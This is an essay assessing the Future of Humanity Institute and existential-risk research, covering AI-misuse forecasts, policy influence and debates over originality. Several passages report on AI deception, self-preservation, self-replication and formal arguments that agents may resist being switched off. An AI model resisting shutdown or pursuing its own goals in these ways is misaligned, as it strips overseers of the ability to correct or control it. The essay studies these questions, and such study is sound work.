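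Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties that could help an AI escape human control, such as deception and self-preservation. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of loss of control. No study showed convincingly that its results would hold in real use. The two studies of whether AI systems can copy themselves without help had conflicting results. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, so a critic might expect a stronger verdict. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

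### People and methods

FHI's early technical researchers tried to turn Bostrom's worry into problems that engineers could solve. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind studied how to interrupt a learning system without distorting what it learns. They imagined a robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors. If people bring it in whenever it rains, it may learn that outdoor work brings little reward and stay inside on dry days too. Armstrong and Orseau showed that some standard learning methods already avoid this mistake and others need only a small change. The paper gave researchers at DeepMind and FHI a definite question to work on, though it did not solve the problem of a superintelligence that resists shutdown.

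Ough reports that Jan Leike, after a period at FHI, helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that score well. According to Ough, every major language model now depends on the method. This is the largest technical change with a link to FHI, but Leike developed the method with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, so FHI deserves only a small share of the credit.

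Owain Evans and two of FHI's research scholars produced a test of truthfulness in 2021, with 817 questions that are easy to answer with a common misconception. The best model they tried answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Ough says major developers still use the test. Another FHI researcher, Eric Drexler, disputed the picture of AI in *Superintelligence*, arguing in 2019 that companies could get most of the benefits from a collection of specialised AI services, without a single agent pursuing its own goals. He was partly right, since most people use AI as a service, but companies have also worked hard to build agents.

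The Governance of AI Program, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe started at FHI in 2017, studied how governments and companies should handle AI even if engineers made it safe. One of its proposals was a "windfall clause", under which companies would promise in advance to share extraordinary profits from AI. No leading company is known to have signed one. According to Sandberg, Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report on China's AI abilities corrected several mistaken beliefs about the country's rivalry with the United States.

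The programme had more obvious effects through its members. Dafoe moved to DeepMind after the programme left Oxford in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Jade Leung, another early member, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models. Anyone can verify these appointments, but not what the same people would have done without FHI.

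### A report that can be checked

In February 2017, FHI held a workshop in Oxford on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. A year later, 26 authors from FHI, CSER, OpenAI and several other organisations published the results as *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped to found Anthropic. The report covered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and included a warning that its scenarios were not definitive forecasts. The University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* was less careful and presented the report as forecasting rapid growth in cybercrime and the misuse of drones over ten years.

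One scenario, about fraud, came true nearly on time. The prediction was that AI would write messages tailored to each victim, and that chatbots might eventually "masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the finance director and other colleagues were all fake. The same year Fred Heiding and colleagues sent volunteers fully automated, personalised emails. In their study, 54% of recipients clicked on the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for generic emails.

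*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also described AI that chooses targets, avoids detection and adapts to a victim's defences, but said such systems might not outdo human hackers for some time. That took longer than five years. In November 2026 Google reported the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

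The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists published reports of attacks in which hackers used AI or probably did. It has 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack itself in none of the 2024 reports and in 79 of the 2026 reports. The trend is steep enough to support the prediction, although the site rates only about half of its cases as confirmed and the totals also depend on how many attacks companies and journalists write about. The site also classes 25 attacks as ones that AI ran on its own, so whether Google's case was the first depends on the definition.

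The physical scenarios have matched later events less closely. In one, a terrorist hides a bomb in an office cleaning robot, which recognises a finance minister and explodes beside her. In another, drones use facial recognition to kill particular people in a crowd. Armed groups use cheap drones, as Islamic State already did when the report came out, but there is no well-documented attack like either of these.

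Accurate warnings don't prove that anyone prepared because of them. The report recommended that researchers assess the risks before publishing work in sensitive areas. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing possible misuse, and released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Cambridge's impact statement *Existential Risk* credits CSER with changing international norms on publishing AI research, and the GPT-2 decision is probably the best example. But OpenAI's own staff had helped to write the report. Meta and several Chinese companies later let anyone download their powerful models, so any such norm did not become international.

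### Parliament, Congress and the United Nations

Claims about political influence need at least as much checking. British universities win public money partly by showing that their research has had effects outside academia, which gives them a reason to describe those effects generously. Even sympathetic accounts can differ. Sandberg says that Bostrom was invited to address the UN General Assembly in 2015, while Ough says that he briefed a UN committee.

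The impact statement also says that CSER created the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, who helped to set up the group while at Cambridge, described the work in the journal *Futures* in 2018. Such groups are informal gatherings of MPs and peers with no power to make law. CSER is also said to have inspired the campaign for a British Future Generations Bill. Lord Bird, a member of the group, introduced a bill modelled on a Welsh act of 2015, which is older than the group, but it did not become law. The group gave researchers a regular audience in Westminster, but nothing in the public record shows that it changed a law.

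*Future Proof* (2021), a report that researchers from FHI and CSER wrote with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, made detailed recommendations on how Britain should prepare for extreme risks, such as appointing a chief risk officer in government. As evidence of its influence, Sandberg cites a speech in which a minister, the Paymaster General, mentioned it favourably. The government's resilience framework of December 2022, which created a post called Head of Resilience, is somewhat better evidence. But the country had just been through a pandemic, and a House of Lords committee had also called for better planning in 2021. Martin Rees, one of CSER's founders, sat on that committee, so the field may have had influence by more than one route, but nobody outside the field seems to have traced the new post to *Future Proof*.

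In September 2021 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Toby Ord's *The Precipice* at the UN General Assembly, saying that humanity is "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". Johnson was speaking about climate change, and he used the line to urge countries to cut emissions before a summit that was already planned. Ord also wrote a section of the UN's *Human Development Report* for 2020 and, by Sandberg's account, advised the Secretary-General's office. All this made existential risk more familiar to diplomats, but the quotation itself changed no policy.

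The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is much stronger evidence, because it is a law. Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters proposed it, and Congress passed it as part of the annual defence bill. As Sundaram and Mani explain, it requires the government to assess global catastrophic risks and account for them in disaster planning. They add that the Act lists examples, including pandemics, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies, without making clear why it includes some hazards and not others. The Act uses Bostrom's term "existential risk" but defines it more narrowly than he does, as the potential for an outcome that would lead to human extinction.

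RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published the required assessment in October 2024. It covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, mainly because of human activity. The assessment marks a change in what the government examines, but it doesn't itself add to stocks of food or vaccines. RAND's president at the time, Jason Matheny, had worked at FHI, so the assessment isn't a wholly independent endorsement of the field. Covid-19 had also given Congress an obvious reason to act, and no outside account shows that a particular centre persuaded the senators.

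The UN's disaster agency and the International Science Council commissioned Sundaram and Mani's 2025 review as a basic introduction to global catastrophic risks. Both work at CSER, which was a partner in the larger project. The review was meant to inform a briefing note on hazards that could become catastrophic. The request shows that UN officials wanted the field's advice, but it does not oblige any government to act.

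### Did the warnings speed up the race?

Some critics agree that the warnings had a large effect but think it was harmful. They argue that Bostrom and his allies may have persuaded rich and ambitious people to build superintelligence by telling them that it was possible and that whoever built it would shape the future.

Good evidence supports part of this charge. Sam Altman praised *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on AI risk, and Elon Musk also recommended it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was probably impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email later came out in a lawsuit. The two men founded OpenAI with several others that December, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the company $30 million. In 2021 some of its staff left to start another competitor, Anthropic, partly because they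 wanted to put more weight on safety.

Altman has also said that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference but did not work at FHI, so Altman's remark is evidence about the wider movement. The technical work also had side effects. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models more obedient and much more pleasant to use, which helped turn them into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted.

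The case against the charge is mostly about timing. Faster chips and larger datasets led to the neural network breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, months before *Superintelligence* came out, and Google researchers invented the design behind modern language models in 2017 to improve translation. Large companies would have competed over such a profitable technology without the philosophers' warnings. Still, the warnings very probably helped create OpenAI and Anthropic, and may have made the race start sooner, though nobody can say by how much.

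In 2016, FHI researchers Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of the danger of a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each can go faster by taking less care. The risk of disaster rises as more teams join, and by that reasoning, founding another company to make AI safer needs a very good justification. The risk can also rise when the teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind is tempted to cut corners.

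### Do they distract from present harms?

A different charge is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as discrimination and the spread of false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how concerned they were about various risks.

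Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, they were much more concerned about the immediate harms. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry and the most dramatic story uses it up.

However, the experiments measured opinions after a brief exposure to headlines, and critics are often more concerned about lawmakers' limited time and limited research budgets. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on the most advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This put severe dangers ahead of some present harms, though the ministers mainly wanted to concentrate on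 crime and national security. The European Union's AI Act deals with both, through rules against discriminatory systems and separate duties for the makers of the most powerful models. A legislature can therefore address both, and there is no good measure of how often concern about one has displaced the other.

### Debate and law by late 2026

When *Superintelligence* came out, few politicians had reason to discuss the loss of control over AI. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed at Bletchley Park in England that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The meeting also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, which reviews the evidence on loss of control. In October 2025 an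 open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

Some of the concern is now in law. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and Uuk and colleagues note that the code of practice written to help them comply lists loss of control as one of four such risks. Companies can choose not to follow the code, but they must still deal with systemic risks. Markus Anderljung, a former member of FHI's governance team, was one of the experts who led the drafting, and the public record shows no more direct link between a centre and a rule. California has required large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York passed a similar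 law in December 2025.

The centres supplied many of the terms and some of the people, but other causes were at least as important. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people could then see how quickly AI was improving. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had done much to invent the technology, began to warn about it in 2023, and many people who had never heard of FHI listened to them. Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that by October 2026 hackers were supervising AI agents that attacked websites by themselves. These attacks gave lawmakers a much more immediate reason to act. The laws reflect these nearer dangers. California's counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, which is far below what the centres would call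 a global catastrophe.

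## How much of this work was new?

Lord Byron reportedly wondered whether people might one day use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet. Beard and Torres count this as an early idea for planetary defence. In 1967 students at MIT worked out a more detailed plan to deflect an asteroid with nuclear bombs on six Saturn V rockets. In the 1990s NASA took up a neglected question when it set out to find most of the large asteroids that pass near the Earth. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened the asteroid's orbit by about half an hour, a result that other astronomers could check.

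Scholars who disagree about how original this work is often have different contributions in mind. Ethicists of technology and existential risk researchers have had few wholly new ideas, but they have a better claim to have made old ideas more precise and persuaded people to study them.

### Does each technology need its own ethics?

By 2008 academics were writing about nanoethics, neuroethics and genethics, and some had begun to discuss a separate ethics for synthetic biology. Critics thought this was mostly relabelling. Grunwald (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, cites an article titled "Nanotech is Novel; the Ethical Issues Are Not". The same year, the bioethicist Søren Holm argued that nanotechnology did not require a new nanoethics. Ferrari reports that another critic, Ball, thought a separate field would be "a grave and possibly dangerous distortion", because biotechnology had already raised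 the same questions.

In *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* (*The New Atlantis*, 2007), Adam Keiper argued that the nanotechnology already on sale raised mainly familiar questions about safety. The fear of a "nano-divide" repeated the 1990s fear of a "digital divide" between people with computers and people without. Keiper accepted that some possible effects of nanotechnology would be truly novel, such as an end to scarcity or a merging of people with machines, but these depended on molecular machines that nobody had built. Bioethicists, by contrast, had started with medicine, which had existed for thousands of years. Even John Weckert, the founding editor of the journal *NanoEthics*, wrote that it was "not clear that the issues will be new in any interesting sense".

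A technology can raise new legal questions even when the moral questions are familiar. Keiper describes a Samsung washing machine that released silver to kill bacteria. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it could regulate the machine as a pesticide, but Samsung could avoid this by dropping the germ-killing claim from its advertisements, without changing the machine. People don't need a new moral principle to see what is wrong with that rule, but they do need to know enough about silver particles and pesticide law to notice the problem.

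### What would justify a separate field?

The most careful analysis is Allhoff's *On the Autonomy and Justification of Nanoethics* (2007), which distinguishes two ways to justify a field. A metaphysical justification requires a moral feature that belongs only, or almost only, to the field's subject. A pragmatic justification requires only that the subject deserves attention in present circumstances.

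Allhoff argues that nanoethics fails the first test, and he matches each of its issues with an older one. Nanoparticles that may damage the lungs resemble asbestos. Tiny tracking devices raise the same conflict between privacy and security as the Patriot Act. If only the rich can afford the benefits, this raises the same question of fairness as genetic enhancement.

He also considers the reply that an old problem can grow so large that it becomes a new one. The world record for the mile improved by 12% between 1913 and 1999, which did not revolutionise running. The number of transistors on an Intel processor rose from 2,300 in 1971 to 1.7 billion in 2007, a factor of about 740,000, and he accepts that this was a revolution. People who predict a nanotechnology revolution need to say what will increase on that scale. One of the most dramatic examples he can find is a carbon material 250 times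 as strong as steel at a tenth of the weight.

This part of his argument is weaker, because a modest technical change can upset a moral concept. The mechanical ventilator, for example, made doctors reconsider what death was, though it did not improve anything 740,000-fold.

Allhoff thinks some other fields more plausibly have a moral feature of their own. Medical ethics deals with sick people who have to trust someone who knows far more than they do. Business ethics deals with whether executives owe anything to people other than shareholders. Environmental ethics deals with what is lost if a theme park replaces a redwood forest and everyone involved makes money. He considers neuroethics the best candidate among the ethics of new technologies, since brain research might change how people understand free will and responsibility.

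But he doubts that any of these fields would pass the test. He says that if none does, failing it is no particular objection to nanoethics. He concludes that nanotechnology deserves ethical attention but not a separate branch of ethics.

Neuroethicists tried hardest to show that their questions were new. The philosopher Roskies (2007), one of the field's founders, agreed in *Neuroethics beyond genethics* that new questions were the main reason to recognise a new field. She listed many questions that neuroethics shared with the ethics of genetics, including consent, fair access and what counts as normal, but argued that it also had some of its own. Ten years later, in *Neuroethics Fifteen Years On*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, she conceded that the questions she was discussing were not new but "newly animated" by advances in neuroscience.

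Adina Roskies has a stronger case that the other half of neuroethics was new. Her 2002 definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, divided the subject into the ethics of neuroscience and the neuroscience of ethics. Researchers in the second area study how the brain makes moral judgements. In 2001, for example, Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they decided whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Philosophers had discussed such cases for decades, but the scans provided a new kind of evidence about how people judge them.

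A different defence of neuroethics does not require its questions to be new. On the page Mind Hacks' *against neuroethics* (2011), the editor of the journal *Neuroethics* accepts that people in other fields could discuss everything neuroethicists discuss. He worries that a neuroscientist who writes about free will may know little philosophy, and that a philosopher is just as likely to know little neuroscience. This is a good reason to bring specialists together, though they could meet without founding a discipline.

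### One ethics for all of them

Erik Parens and Josephine Johnston of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, questioned neuroethics in 2007, though not the word itself. *Response by Erik Parens & Josephine Johnston* (2008) restates their three worries: that ethicists will reinvent old arguments, exaggerate what science reveals about human nature, and exaggerate what ethicists can tell anyone to do. In *Ethics* (2008), a one-page article in *Science*, they and Jacob Moses then urged ethicists and funders to "resist balkanization".

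The following year, Parens, Johnston and Moses proposed an alternative in *Ethical Issues in Synthetic Biology*, recommending a single ethics of emerging technologies. According to the Center for American Progress's summary, they reasoned that the technologies were converging and sharing tools, so the ethical questions were converging too. The technologies could all cause physical harm, such as pollution or a new weapon, and other harms, such as unfair distribution.

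In *Nano-ethics as NEST-ethics*, Swierstra and Rip (2007) had already reached a similar view by studying how people argue about new and emerging science and technology (NEST). They found that these debates follow recurring patterns whatever the technology, though a few issues were specific to nanotechnology, such as what happens when people delegate decisions to smart devices.

Sorting fields by what is unique to each can also lead to absurd results. *The Failure of the Uniqueness Approach* gives the example of a sensor small enough to put inside a single cell. Sensors raised problems of surveillance long before nanotechnology, so by this logic the tiny sensor belongs to "sensorethics".

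Advocates of a single field have partly succeeded. *NanoEthics* dropped its original subtitle, which referred to technologies that converge at the nanoscale, and is now a journal of "new and emerging technologies". But neuroethics kept its own journals and societies, probably because it has patients, clinicians and a steady supply of new devices.

The best candidate for a new question may be what people would owe to software with interests of its own. In 2021 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that "one person, one vote" depends on nobody being able to make a million adult copies of themselves before an election. Fairness is an old principle, but philosophers had rarely needed to ask what it requires when beings can be copied.

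### Older versions of the famous ideas

Existential risk researchers also built on earlier work, and usually cited it.

| Idea | Forerunners | What later researchers added | Who has used it since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction is far worse than the deaths it involves | Henry Sidgwick (19th century), Carl Sagan (1983), Derek Parfit (1984) | Bostrom included other permanent losses and weighed safety against speed | Effective altruists and their donors |
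| Machines that design better machines could leave people far behind | I. J. Good (1965) | Bostrom analysed how fast this might happen and what goals the machines might have | AI companies and safety researchers |
| Our place in human history is evidence about when it will end | Brandon Carter (1983), John Leslie (1996) | Bostrom set out the assumptions about observers that the argument needs | Philosophers, and researchers on natural risks and alien life |
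| Scientists should sometimes withhold results | Leo Szilard (1939) | Bostrom classified the ways true information can do harm | Biosecurity researchers and some AI developers |
| When several people judge independently, the most optimistic one decides | Petroleum engineers studying auctions (1971) | Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg applied it to altruists and proposed a rule of restraint | Biosecurity researchers and effective altruists |

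The moral argument has the longest history. The Victorian utilitarian Sidgwick wrote that, from a utilitarian point of view, it would be the greatest conceivable crime for everyone to refuse to have children. Sagan had already done the arithmetic in 1983. He supposed that humanity might last another ten million years with a steady population, which gave 500 trillion people yet to be born, and concluded that the stakes in a nuclear war that caused extinction were a million times greater than in one that killed hundreds of millions. Bostrom's numbers twenty years later were far larger, but his more original step was to show that the same reasoning favours safety over faster progress.

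I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codes, gave the central argument about superintelligence in a few sentences. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and added that people would need the machine to remain docile. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated the speed of improvement as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of further progress. Nobody can yet measure either quantity well enough to predict the outcome, but the formula shows what people disagree about when one expects a takeover in days and another expects decades. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already described "drives" similar to the goals that Bostrom later said almost any AI would have.

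Later work on Carter and Leslie's doomsday argument is a clearer example of what can be gained by making an existing argument more precise. Suppose about 100 billion people have lived so far, and humanity will total either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If someone treats herself as a random member of the species, she is 1,000 times more likely to be among the first 100 billion if the total is the smaller one. If she began by thinking the two totals equally likely, she should now be 99.9% sure of the smaller one, which would mean that humanity will end fairly soon. The argument assumes that people should reason as if they were random members of some group of observers. Bostrom examined this assumption in a 2002 book and showed how much depends on the choice of group. Under a rival assumption, her existence is itself evidence for a larger population, which exactly cancels the shift toward the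 smaller total. The later work did not settle whether the argument is right, but it showed where its supporters and critics disagree.

Bostrom mainly contributed a vocabulary for discussing dangerous information. Biologists already had their own literature on the subject, including a 2004 report by an American expert committee that listed seven kinds of experiment needing special review. In 2019 Gregory Lewis and colleagues, several of them at FHI, used Bostrom's categories to discuss biotechnology.

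The unilateralist's curse was a more substantial addition. It extends the winner's curse, the tendency of auction winners to overpay, which engineers had noticed when oil companies lost money on drilling rights. Losing bidders pay nothing, but Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg saw that the mistake is much worse when everyone has to live with the most optimistic person's decision. The economist Martin Weitzman described a related problem in 2015, in which the country that wants the most artificial cooling sets the temperature for the whole planet. Weitzman's countries want different things, whereas the unilateralist's curse can lead even people with the same aims to cause harm.

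### What insiders and reviewers made of it

In his final report, Sandberg writes that it is striking how many basic concepts "originally invented at FHI" have become almost commonplace, but his own footnotes contradict some of his examples. FHI opened in 2005, but Bostrom published on existential risk and differential technological development in 2002 and on astronomical waste in 2003. Sandberg also lists exploratory engineering, the use of known physics to work out what future machines could do. He says Eric Drexler pioneered it at FHI, but Drexler had been doing such work since the 1980s and joined only in 2011. Information hazards and the unilateralist's curse do date from the institute's years.

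Two of Sandberg's other claims are too generous. He calls Toby Ord's *The Precipice* the first book-length treatment of existential risk for a wide audience, but Martin Rees had published one in 2003, and Beard and Torres trace such books back to Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979). He also says a Covid-19 paper by FHI's Jan Brauner and colleagues is among the ten most widely referenced in the history of *Science*. That cannot be true of academic citations, because the journal's most cited papers have tens of thousands and this one has far fewer. He may have meant a measure of online attention.

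Elsewhere Sandberg is more careful, acknowledging that FHI was often not the only early group and that many of its associates "contributed the lion's share of field building".

The Covid-19 paper is still a good example of a result that other epidemiologists can test with different data. Brauner and colleagues compared government measures in 41 countries during the first wave. They found that closing schools and universities, closing many businesses and limiting gatherings to ten people each reduced transmission considerably, while adding a stay-at-home order made a smaller difference.

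Sandberg, Drexler and Ord produced another checkable result in 2018, on why nobody has found intelligent aliens. Suppose nine independent conditions must hold for a star to produce a civilisation, and the best guess for each is a 10% chance. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that gives about 100 civilisations, so it seems puzzling that we haven't found any. But if each chance could be anything from zero to 20%, the average number of civilisations is still 100, while the probability that the galaxy contains none is about 21%. Much of the puzzle came from using single best guesses and ignoring how uncertain they were. Anyone with a computer can repeat the calculation, which doesn't depend on any view about ethics or AI.

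Philosophers' opinions of FHI varied. Ough quotes an Oxford academic from another department who had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it". He also reports that Parfit was said to have called *Superintelligence* a "work of importance", though Bostrom had lodged in Parfit's house.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015. He objected that Bostrom assumed too readily that great intelligence brings almost unlimited power, and that he exaggerated how hard it is to teach a machine ethics. Davis suggested choosing some admirable people who have died and telling the machine to do nothing they would have seriously disapproved of. Some readers found this flippant, but today's language models can predict quite well what a given person would disapprove of. The proposal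 doesn't address Bostrom's deeper worry, that a machine may understand what people want and still pursue other goals.

David Thorstad has written the most sustained academic criticism of *The Precipice*, in a series of online essays called "Exaggerating the Risks". He argues that Ord gives little evidence for some of his risk estimates. On climate change, for example, Ord looked at several ways that warming might destroy humanity's future and found none convincing, but still put the risk at 1 in 1,000 to allow for what scientists may have missed. The book is original in comparing so many dangers, and that comparison depends on the accuracy of the estimates.

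### Cowen's complaint

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen said he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world, and had found that there wasn't one. People who worry about climate change or epidemics can point to models, and anyone who disagrees can examine the assumptions and test them against data. He urged those who feared AI to produce models too, and to submit their work to ordinary scientific scrutiny.

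The complaint, taken literally, was wrong. A journal had published FHI's model of a race between AI teams in 2016. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues presented a mathematical argument about power-seeking at NeurIPS, a leading peer-reviewed AI conference. In a simple version, a machine can reach four final states, one of which is being switched off. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the four, there is a three-in-four chance that it will have a reason to avoid being switched off. With a hundred possible final states, the chance is 99 in 100.

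But this result is about machines that pursue a randomly chosen goal perfectly. Developers don't choose goals at random, and the systems they train don't pursue them perfectly. Turner himself has warned against applying the result directly to trained systems.

Philosophers and economists have published more since Cowen spoke. Elliott Thornley, then at GPI, proved that agents meeting some reasonable-looking conditions will often try to influence whether people switch them off. J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's claim that almost any goal leads to the same dangerous means. He found that a machine with random desires would tend to protect those desires and keep its options open, but would have no general tendency to gather resources. He concluded that this is at best weak support for Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe. The economist Charles Jones modelled how much risk of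 extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth, but he took the risk as given.

These papers are the kind of formal work Cowen asked for, which critics can examine. Gallow's paper shows why Cowen was right to ask, since the formal version supported only part of what Bostrom had claimed. But Cowen wanted a model of the whole process, tested against data, and nobody has published one. Anyone who built one now would have to guess most of the important numbers, so the model would be easier to criticise but not necessarily more accurate.

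### Does being early count?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) correctly noted in its closing statement that leading AI laboratories and government agencies now work on topics that were once studied at the margins of one philosophy department. This is the best evidence that FHI chose at least one important subject before most academics did, but it is much weaker evidence that its researchers knew what would happen.

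Good had the idea early, but he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. Bostrom did better with a narrower forecast. In a paper from the late 1990s, he estimated a range for the computing power needed to match a human brain, and predicted that computers would reach the lower end between 2004 and 2008 and the upper end between 2015 and 2024. The fastest supercomputers passed those marks in about 2005 and 2018. He was mostly extending a well-known trend, but he gave dates that could have proved wrong.

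Bostrom's later forecasts were looser. *Superintelligence* reported a survey in which the typical expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and Bostrom wrote that the experts had put too little weight on later dates. Given how fast AI has progressed since then, his view now looks too cautious. The book also discussed brain emulation and genetic selection as routes to superintelligence, and said little about the large language models that now dominate the field.

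A fair assessment also has to include the subjects that did not take off. FHI's early researchers took molecular manufacturing about as seriously as AI, and a group that studies enough remote possibilities will probably be early on one of them. They still deserve credit for working on AI safety when it could harm an academic career, and for having people ready when the subject became urgent. But rapid progress in AI confirms only that AI was worth studying. Whether people will lose control of it is a separate prediction, for which the researchers gave no date.
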